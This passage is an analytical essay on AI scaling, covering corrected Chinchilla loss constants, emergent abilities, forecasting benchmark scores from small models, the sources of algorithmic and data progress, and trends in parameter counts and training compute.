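L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text take a hundred times the compute:

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

A hundredfold increase in the scale of training halved the part of the loss that training can remove, from 0.25 to 0.12. Another hundredfold increase would halve it again, removing only about 0.06. At fivefold growth a year, each hundredfold increase takes a little under three years.

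The change in prediction looks tiny. A loss of 1.94 means the model gives the right next token a probability of about 14% on (geometric) average. At 1.81 the figure is 16%, and at 1.69, the floor that a perfect predictor of text would reach, it is 18%. Chinchilla is therefore about four percentage points short of perfect prediction. As with Gwern's pronouns, we can't tell from the numbers alone whether those four points contain very little or nearly everything of interest.

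The formula also shows why parameter count is a poor measure of progress. An infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of 1.85, worse than the 1.81 of a model ten times Chinchilla's size trained on ten times as much text.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the constants were inaccurate. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The precision reported for the original fit would have required some 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. One of the lead researchers on the original study confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them. The published constants also implied about 70 tokens per parameter,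 whereas the new ones agree with the 20 that Chinchilla used.

With the revised constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35, β = 0.37), the predicted loss is 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the model trained with a hundred times the compute. Chinchilla's predicted loss has barely changed, but the floor has risen by 0.12, as much as the original formula predicted a hundredfold increase in compute would reduce the loss. Chinchilla's removable loss is therefore 0.16 instead of 0.25. Two fits to much the same data thus give similar predictions for existing models but differ by more than a third on how much loss is left to remove.

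For Gopher, which used about the same compute as Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.99 with the old constants and 2.00 with the new ones. The better split between parameters and data was therefore worth 30–45% as much as a hundredfold increase in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) converts the change in the recommended split into a compute multiplier, like any other algorithmic gain.

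It is uncertain how far such a curve can be extended. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes a scaling law as a local empirical model, because the slope can differ from one range to another. Hoffmann and colleagues found that their curve bent slightly at the upper end. Still, the main result has held up through all the corrections. Within a fixed recipe, more scale lowers the loss by an amount that developers can estimate in advance.

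### Abilities that appear suddenly

How dangerous a model is depends on its abilities, not its loss. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) showed that abilities can change abruptly while loss falls smoothly. It defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then their scores jumped. On an exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3–5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

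In one case, scaling up produced an ability that researchers had thought would require a new design. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected the model's design was the reason, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without that change, using about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3.

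Some techniques help only when models are large enough, which makes them scale-dependent advances in the sense used earlier. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Training on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and larger ones better. The compute needed for an ability also varies between models. LaMDA, another Google model, needed about five times as much as GPT-3 to do the same arithmetic, and Wei and colleagues expected better data to lower such thresholds.

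Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way answers are scored, as in the earlier example of the ten-digit answer. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), most of the curves became smooth when they plotted the results with continuous scores. Wei and colleagues had already found a similar pattern on six of their tasks, where models that scored no better than chance still gave the right answer a steadily higher probability as they grew.

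That can't be the whole explanation, because some jumps remain when the scoring method changes. Wei and colleagues also found jumps on multiple-choice questions, which have no intermediate steps on which to lose credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a test on two sets of exam questions that replaced accuracy with the probability of the right answer and a continuous measure of error. Performance still began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* describes several continuous measures of a small model's output that all shifted at the same point, which suggests that something inside the model had reorganised.

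The dispute matters less for danger than it seems to, because a model's chance of completing an attack with many steps rises sharply even if its reliability at each step improves smoothly. If an attack requires 50 steps to all go right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about once in 200 attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed about three times in five.

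That threshold depends on the attacker as well as the model. Someone who can run the attack 500 times without being noticed, and can tell when it has worked, has a better than 90% chance of success even with the weaker model. An evaluator who gave the same model ten attempts would most likely score it zero. In a laboratory, where one attempt takes weeks, the weaker model would be close to useless.

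If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about a given ability, some measurement will start to change before the ability appears. But Wei and colleagues pointed out that knowing the probability of right answers is rising isn't enough to predict the scale at which the score will rise sharply.

### Forecasting test scores from small models

The obvious way to close that gap is to fit a curve to small models' test scores and extend it to larger models, but early results were poor. A 2025 study, also led by Lourie, found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably enough for this. Some scores stay flat and then jump, some get worse with scale, and some get worse before they get better.

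One response is to forecast without assuming a particular shape of curve. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to make the forecasts, using the records of 144 training runs with models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The network takes a new model's scores over the first 20% of training, along with how well the model predicts each of many thousands of tokens, and forecasts the scores for the remaining 80%. Over 66 tasks, its forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points. The usual S-shaped curve was off by 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues had given it the model's true later loss, which wouldn't be known in a real forecast. The network's uncertainty estimates were also accurate, as ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

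These errors are small, but the task is easier than the one a safety team faces. The forecaster needs data from the first fifth of the run, and by then the developer has already bought the chips and begun training. Extrapolating fivefold within one run is also a much smaller jump than going from a cheap experiment to a frontier model.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for a measurement that changes before a model's test scores do. They run a model on an expert's worked solution and record, at each token, the probability the model gave the expert's token, where that token ranked among the model's predictions, and how uncertain the predictions were. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign a high probability to each correct step. Across 18 reasoning models and six difficult tests, a combination of these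 measurements ranked the models with a correlation of 0.81 to their true order, where 1 is perfect. Loss on ordinary web text had a correlation of 0.36. In forecasts of scores across an 18-fold range of compute, the new measurements roughly halved the error of existing methods.

Loss is a good guide to abilities only among models trained with the same recipe. Lourie and colleagues rely on work which found that models with equal pretraining loss have equal abilities, but that finding holds only if the pretraining data stay the same. Patel and colleagues compared models from six families with different data and different post-training, so the poor results they got from ordinary loss don't contradict it.

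The most striking forecasts come from giving small models help. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, start from the problem that on a hard test every small model scores near zero, which leaves no trend to extend. They therefore make easier versions of the same test by showing the model part of a worked solution, either the opening or the whole text with some words hidden. In a third method, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each token the weaker one writes. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, and more help has much the same effect as more scale. They describe both with a single S-shaped curve:

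**accuracy ≈ σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)**

Here *C* is the logarithm of the model's training compute, *H* is the amount of help, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. Results from small models given plenty of help show how steep the curve is. Setting *H* to zero and increasing *C* then gives the forecast for a larger model working without help.

One test of forecasting with hints used Delphi, a series of open models trained on one recipe with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. Without hints, the models scored almost nothing on a test of school mathematics problems until 10²² FLOP. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, the method forecast the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points, although that model used a thousand times as much compute. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and one fitted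 to models up to 10²² FLOP was 12 points too low. Across several model families and harder tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one family, an ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest models predicted a score near 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

The result is less robust than the headline figure suggests. When van Adrichem and colleagues used a single training run at each level of compute instead of averaging up to three, the mean error on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Delphi is also the only one of their five families that its makers built as a proper series using one data recipe, so the long extrapolation has been cleanly demonstrated only once.

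### Foreseeing a dangerous ability

Supporting the growth argument would require such forecasts for hacking or weapons design instead of school mathematics. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest their method could help safety teams anticipate the scale at which dangerous capabilities appear, but they haven't tried it on one. If it worked as well there as on Delphi, it could give a little over four years' warning, which is how long a thousandfold increase in compute takes at the recent growth rate of fivefold a year.

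There are several obstacles to using this method to forecast dangerous capabilities. Delphi's largest model used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest runs of 2025, so nobody has shown that the curve holds at the frontier. Giving hints also requires a worked solution to every problem. For hacking, a developer could replay the first part of a successful attack and let the model finish it, as van Adrichem and colleagues suggest for agents in general. But one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network costs $3,000–5,000 with a frontier model, and forecasts need many attempts. For biological weapons, the worked solution would itself be dangerous, so a safety team would have to use harmless substitutes.

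The errors are also large compared with the low success rates at which a model can become dangerous. A four-point error makes little difference if the danger begins at a 50% success rate, but for an attacker who can freely try 500 times, it begins below 1%. The curve in the best Delphi fit is flat below 2.5%, so it can't distinguish a harmless model from one that such an attacker could use.

A forecast also relies on the large model being built the same way as the small ones. If a developer fits a curve to pretrained models and then adds reasoning training, which has its own scaling curves, or better agent software, the ability may appear much earlier than the curve predicted. Experiments can account for this only if the small models get the same additions, and some techniques, such as the step-by-step reasoning that Wei and colleagues studied, don't help small models.

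Finally, researchers can't forecast an ability until someone has thought of it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, and it learned arithmetic as a by-product. Wei and colleagues thought it likely that nobody knew every task such models could do from a few examples. A test with hints can show when a model will learn an ability on a safety team's list, but if an ability isn't on the list, the team will have no curve for it until someone happens to find it in a finished model.

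## Experiments that vary the algorithm

The opposite experiment keeps compute fixed and changes the algorithm. Researchers train one model with an old component and another with its replacement, then work out how many times as much compute the old version would need to match the new one. This multiple is the compute-equivalent gain. If the new version reaches the same loss with half the compute, the gain is 2×.

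People usually quote the gain as a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study led by Hans Gundlach at MIT, treats it as a function of compute, f(C), defined so that these two perform equally well:

**old algorithm with compute C ↔ new algorithm with compute C / f(C)**

One small experiment is enough to measure f(C) if it is the same at every scale. But if f(C) grows with compute, the advance is scale-dependent, and a test on a small model will underestimate its benefit to larger ones.

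### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters and put older components back one at a time. For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that could be reached with every version.

The largest gain, 87%, came from applying normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, earlier in each layer. Using AdamW, the standard optimiser (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes), instead of the simpler SGD gave a 67% gain. A newer way of encoding the order of tokens gave 44%, and a newer activation function 17%. Changing the schedule for lowering the learning rate made less than 5% difference.

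Together, these changes gave a smaller gain than multiplying their separate gains predicts. With all of them in place, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced, rather than the predicted 21.7 times. Four changes made to the transformer since 2017 together gave a measured gain of 1.33×, rather than the predicted 3.55×. Gundlach and colleagues compare the separate tests to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The old engine may run worse there than in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit, so the test exaggerates the modern engine's importance. The 1.33× figure is uncertain. It comes from curves fitted across several model sizes, whereas comparing individual training runs gives 2.7×.

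Some advances were too hard to test on such small models, so the study took estimates from other work: 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Combined with the gains the study measured, these come to about 76×. An earlier statistical estimate for 2012 to 2023 was 22,000×, which left a factor of about 290 to explain.

### A gap that widens with compute

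To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million. An LSTM keeps a running summary of the text, while a transformer can directly access any earlier token. The part of the loss that training can remove fell as a power law for both, but the exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers.

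That small difference has a large effect. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. In general, if the removable loss falls as C^−p with the old algorithm and as C^−q with the new one, then:

**f(C) ∝ C^(1 − p/q)**

If the two exponents were equal, the power would be zero and the gain would stay constant. Here the power is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The study treats the later changes to the transformer as scale-independent because a version with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093.

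The other scale-dependent change corrected Kaplan and colleagues' advice on dividing compute between parameters and data. It required a better rule for sizing models but no new architecture. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss was right and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the older rule. By their equation, the compute saving from the correction is almost nothing at 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 1.2× at 10²⁰, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18× at 10²⁴. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake lasted until 2022 partly because it wasted little compute until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. The calculation uses the published constants that Besiroglu and colleagues found to be inaccurate, and nobody knows how closely most developers followed the old rule.

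Extending both results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute budget that the study assigns to 2023, gives this breakdown:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by the old rule | 352× | 72% |
| Old sizing rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else counted, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

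The shares use logarithms because gains multiply, so two successive tenfold gains each count as half of a hundredfold gain. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed progress. The 22,000× figure is still 6.5 times the reconstructed total.

### How one invention can look like steady progress

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the effect with a graph. The horizontal axis shows training compute, with each step a tenfold increase, and the vertical axis shows capability. Each algorithm is a rising line. A scale-independent advance shifts the whole line to the left, so the compute-equivalent gain, which is the horizontal distance between the old and new lines, is the same at every scale. A scale-dependent advance makes the line steeper, so the two lines start close together and the gap widens as compute increases.

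Suppose a developer switches to the steeper line once and afterwards only buys more chips. Each year's model lies further to the right, where the gap is wider, so anyone who compares it with the old algorithm will find that efficiency has improved again, although nobody has changed the code. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example in which the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale. Measured against the LSTM, that single switch produces nearly 40% progress a year for seven years.

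The apparent rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of one series of mixture-of-experts transformers, trained with increasing compute, improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary transformers, the same series is always twice as efficient, so its rate of progress is zero.

### Few inventions, with large effects

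This is the best experimental support so far for the idea that few coding advances are needed. Much of the progress that seemed to come from many inventions may have come from using two of them at larger scale. A developer who adopted the transformer early, corrected the sizing rule and otherwise only added compute would have achieved most of the gain that the study could reconstruct.

But that developer could not have done without those two changes. On the study's figures, an LSTM would have needed about 1,300 times as much compute, or 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, to match a 2023 model. At the study's compute growth rate of 4.1× a year, the LSTM would have reached that point about five years later, and the delay would have lengthened as the gap between the two designs widened. The changes were therefore indispensable in practice, although the LSTM's loss was still falling and it might eventually have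 reached the same abilities with far more compute.

Architectures other than the transformer can also scale well. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models to compare xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, with a standard transformer. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and the largest runs used 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. xLSTM had the lower loss at every level of compute they tested. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the text's length, whereas xLSTM's grows only in proportion to the length. An xLSTM can therefore have more parameters for the same compute. When Beck and colleagues plotted the best models of both kinds by parameter count, the losses lay close to a single line, which suggests that xLSTM does better mainly because of these extra parameters. Three of the five researchers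 work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM, and the comparison did not include mixture-of-experts transformers. Even so, it shows that at least two designs scale well. Both had to be invented, since the plain LSTM's loss fell more slowly with scale.

Two big changes are too few to predict a third. In *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a discussion of the study on the forum LessWrong, one commenter concluded that software alone would bring only modest gains once compute stopped growing, because all the other changes had been small. Another drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that if two changes did so much, nobody can know what the next one will do. The experiments are compatible with both views, because they measure only how much past inventions contributed and don't show how many more there are to find.

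### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The largest transformer in the study had 29 million parameters and was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. That is roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the rule of thumb for training compute, so the estimate for 2023 extends the lines across almost five orders of magnitude. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips of a type released in 2017.

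Small errors in slope produce very large errors in the total gain over such a distance. Gundlach and colleagues held the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP and changed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction. The total gain then ranged from 485× to 35,860×. An earlier estimate, in the abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, was 6,930×, about twice the current 3,360×. The two changes' share of the total, now 88%, is more stable. It was close to 90% in the earlier version and stayed above half when the researchers varied the slopes.

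Poor tuning of the LSTM could also have produced part of the difference, much as poor settings distorted the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found. Researchers have studied the scaling of transformers far more thoroughly than that of LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each family and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than a single-layer one, but they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope. All their models also used passages of only 128 tokens, so the results don't cover long documents, where later work on attention has mattered most.

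The study probably undervalues mixture-of-experts. It uses a fixed gain of 2×, but Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models for *Towards Greater Leverage* and found that the gain over an ordinary transformer grows as a power of compute, passing 7× at 10²² FLOP. To check this, they built a model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token. It slightly outperformed an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses this result to argue that scale-dependence matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues thought. Replacing 2× with 7× would raise their total to nearly 12,000×. It would also raise the number of major advances from two to three, which strengthens the case for scale-dependence but slightly weakens the claim that major advances were few.

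### Advances that work without more compute

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) examined whether restricting access to chips would stop progress. They sorted advances into compute-dependent ones, whose main benefits appear at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. Most of their estimates of the gains in compute efficiency come from figures in the papers that introduced each idea. For example, in the original translation tests, a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did as well as an older system trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹. From this and a similar comparison, they put the transformer's gain at 20–50×. They estimate gains of 7–11× for mixture-of-experts and about 1.7× each for two compute-independent advances, layer normalisation and rotary position encoding.

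They then trained small versions of GPT-2 at two sizes, adding one component at a time:

| Component added | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| The three above together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
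| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Sanderson and colleagues classed the first three components as compute-independent and the last two, which reduce the memory attention uses or the computation it needs on long texts, as compute-dependent. They conclude that the largest gains need large compute, but that developers with limited hardware can still make progress through better algorithms.

Their experiments support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. Neither of the compute-dependent components they tested beat the baseline. At the larger size, sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the baseline (3.42 against 3.54), which is hard to reconcile with a gain below 1, so that entry deserves little weight. The supposedly compute-independent gains also shrank as the model grew, with the combined gain falling by almost half. The experiments covered only two model sizes,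 about a factor of two apart, so they can't show whether the decline would continue. All the runs stopped after 50,000 steps, whereas full training of the larger model takes about 600,000.

Work on optimisers gives a clearer example of a gain that shrinks as models get larger. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, several of which had been claimed to double training speed. Much of the claimed advantage came from comparing carefully tuned new optimisers with a poorly tuned baseline. In one widely used set-up, adjusting AdamW's learning rate alone made training twice as fast. Once all the optimisers were tuned, the best alternatives were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Adding up the published claims would therefore greatly overstate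 how much new algorithms speed up the training of large models.

If the most valuable advances are clearly better only at scale, growth in compute may also help people find them. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody has yet discovered the transformer. With today's compute, even a badly built one might outperform an LSTM by a factor of a hundred, and researchers could hardly miss it. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a summary by one of Sanderson's co-researchers, reports an objection from Tom Davidson. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithms have kept improving although few groups can afford frontier runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. The disagreement matters most for whether AI systems could improve themselves without more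 hardware.

### Better data, and runs that don't fail

Gundlach and colleagues did not test data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) argues that data is the main source of what people call algorithmic progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) describes an experiment that partly fills this gap. The researchers took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. The newest data gave a 12.0× gain over the oldest, and the newest model recipe gave a 3.7× gain.

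The researchers describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But the gains overlap when measured in compute. Multiplying them gives 44×, while the measured improvement from the 2019 pair to the 2025 pair was about 15× over six years, or 1.57× a year. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern among model components.

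If work on data counts as a coding advance, its large share here weakens the claim that few such advances are needed. But the result may not hold for frontier models. A small model has limited capacity and benefits from carefully selected text, while a large one can absorb far more and may do better with a bigger, less carefully filtered collection. Forethought cites work in which filtering helped at low compute and did harm at high compute. The tests were also mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, which favour some datasets over others.

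*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses a complete system as a rough check. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. A recent program called nanochat can train a model that matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the reduction might come from cheaper hardware (6×), better learning algorithms (5×), engineering for the particular chips (2.5×) and better data (8×). The breakdown is a guess chosen to fit the total, but it also makes data the largest single factor.

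Every experiment of this kind has a further limitation. Compute-equivalent gain measures how much compute an advance saves in reaching a given score, but some advances matter because they allow a large run to finish at all. As developers add parameters and chips, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow. According to Dwarkesh Podcast, model research in these years contributed mainly by preventing such failures rather than by saving compute. A fix for one of these failures has a measured gain of about 1× when tested in a small model that would not have failed anyway.

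*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that AdamW gives only a 1.67× gain over SGD, and that this gain hardly changes with scale. But Gundlach and colleagues also found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD in batches of more than 128 passages. Frontier developers use far larger batches to keep thousands of chips busy at once.

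## Records of how large models have become and how far growth can go

Premise 1 says that developers have been scaling up models exponentially, which is true of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the five largest language models at any given time grows fivefold per year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. It has increased by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020.

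By the rule of thumb for training compute, GPT-3 took about 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. That is about 1,600 times as much, an increase of a little over fourfold a year for five years.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges having limited data on closed models beyond early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. The fivefold growth rate is well supported up to early 2025 but closer to an assumption after that.

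### Parameter counts rose and then fell

Growth in the parameter counts of frontier language models slowed after GPT-3, and the counts appear to have fallen after GPT-4. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, traces the rise from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3, a 1,500-fold increase in two years. The next tenfold increase, to a reported 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, took two years and nine months. Had that slower pace continued, frontier models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Erdil instead estimated about 200 billion for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both of which were better models than GPT-4.

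The main cause was demand. Until GPT-4, developers chose a model's size to get the most ability from a given training budget. Once hundreds of millions of people were using the models, the cost of answering users, which depends on model size, mattered as much as the cost of training. Answering takes a third as much compute per token as training, so once a model has generated more than three times as many tokens as it was trained on, answering has used more compute than training.

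According to the loss formula, with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues corrected, a model half the size of Chinchilla needs a little under three times as much text to reach the same loss, which raises the training compute by about a third. But the smaller model needs only half as much compute for each token it generates, so it uses less compute overall after generating roughly 3 trillion tokens, which is only 3,000 tokens for each of a billion users. Meta made this choice between Llama 2 and Llama 3, keeping the 70-billion-parameter version the same size and using nearly all the extra training compute to train on more text.

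Erdil gives several other causes. Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the older sizing rule already favoured smaller models trained on more data. Developers also distilled small models from large ones. Erdil thinks GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably both made this way, which would mean that larger models existed that the public never used. Longer answers also made speed more valuable. A model used to be fast enough if it kept up with a human reader, but one that writes ten tokens of hidden reasoning for each token it displays has to be much faster.

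The correction to the sizing rule could happen only once, and Erdil expected demand to grow less abruptly in future. Erdil therefore gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4, but a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years. Growth has resumed among open models, whose sizes are public. Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters in 2024, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model, has 1.6 trillion.

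### Estimating the size of a closed model

Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, but outsiders can estimate them from a model's speed and price. In late 2024, OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100–150 tokens a second and charged $10 per million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than 55 tokens a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil modelled how fast GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it could run on chips rented at $3 an hour, and found that GPT-4o's speed and price were consistent with a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size. Erdil thought this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The method relies on an assumed profit margin, and it underestimates a model's size if the company runs its chips more efficiently, or stores each parameter with less precision, than assumed.

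Factual recall can be used to check a model's size without relying on prices. A model can't work out the year in which an obscure museum opened. It has to have stored that fact, and each parameter can store only a limited amount. A test from April 2026 uses this idea, with 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity. Across 93 open models of known size, the share of correct answers rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. This relationship can be used to estimate a closed model's size from its score. When each open model's size was estimated from the other 92, the result was within a factor of two of the true size for 72% of them. The 90% band for a single model runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate.

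These are its latest estimates for some models released up to mid-2026:

| Model | Best estimate of parameters | 90% band |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 5.3 trillion | 1.7–17.1 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.24 trillion | 0.07–0.75 trillion |

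The true uncertainty is wider than these bands. The first version of the test put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Removing ambiguous questions and a scoring rule that inflated small models' scores cut that to 1.5 trillion, and the current figure comes from a third way of scoring. Above a trillion parameters, the line is based on only two open models. The test also underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer, such as Claude Opus 4.8, which declines far more often than earlier versions did.

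Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts tested but failed to recall 26–34% of them when asked directly. Letting the models reason first reduced the failures to 11–12%. If a developer improves a model's recall, its score will go up and it will seem to have grown, even if its size hasn't changed.

Both methods indicate that parameter counts fell in 2024, but they differ on how much. On the recall test, GPT-4 scored 68.6% and GPT-4o 65.4%, which correspond to about 620 billion and 390 billion parameters. That is a fall of a little over a third, while Erdil's estimate implies a fall of almost nine-tenths. With threefold errors in either direction, both could be right. Neither method supports exponential growth in parameters, and neither is precise enough to show how much larger the models of 2026 are than GPT-4.

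### Skill takes up less room, but facts don't

Smaller models got better partly because developers learned to fit more ability into each parameter. Under the so-called densing law, capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. At that rate, a model could match one from a year earlier with less than a tenth of the parameters.

The law fails on the recall test. If it applied to facts, scores at a given model size would have risen by about 15 points a year. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by less than 2 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Unlike the size estimates, this finding held up under every re-analysis. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that require reasoning, scores at a given size rose by about 2 points a month. So a small model from 2026 does much better on reasoning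 questions than a model of the same size from 2023, but about the same on questions about obscure facts.

Part of the gain in reasoning comes from more training, which is also a form of scaling. The law counts parameters but ignores training compute, and developers have been training small models on more and more text. A 70-billion-parameter model that improves because it had several times as much training counts as denser under the law, even though the improvement took more compute.

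This makes parameter count a poor warning sign for dangerous capabilities. Hacking and AI research depend heavily on reasoning, which models small enough for many people to run can now do. Models still need more parameters to store obscure facts, including some of the knowledge behind biological weapons, but an agent with a search tool can look up published facts.

### Where the growth in compute comes from

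Premise 1 therefore holds for training compute, and premise 3 requires that growth to continue. Developers have increased training compute by using more chips, running them for longer and buying better ones. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models rises about 3.5-fold a year, and that the computing power a dollar buys has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying these increases gives compute growth of 5.2-fold a year, very close to the measured rate.

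Chip supply grows more slowly. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which takes better chips into account, grows about 2.5-fold a year. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, though they aren't statistically significant. If the largest training run needs five times as much compute each year and the world's new capacity grows only 2.5-fold, a gap of a factor of two opens up every year:

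5 ÷ 2.5 = 2

Longer training runs account for part of the twofold yearly gap between growth in training compute and growth in computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year. To make up the remaining factor of about 1.4 (2 ÷ 1.4), the largest run's share of the world's new chips must also grow about 1.4-fold a year. If neither run length nor that share can keep rising, training compute can grow only as fast as capacity.

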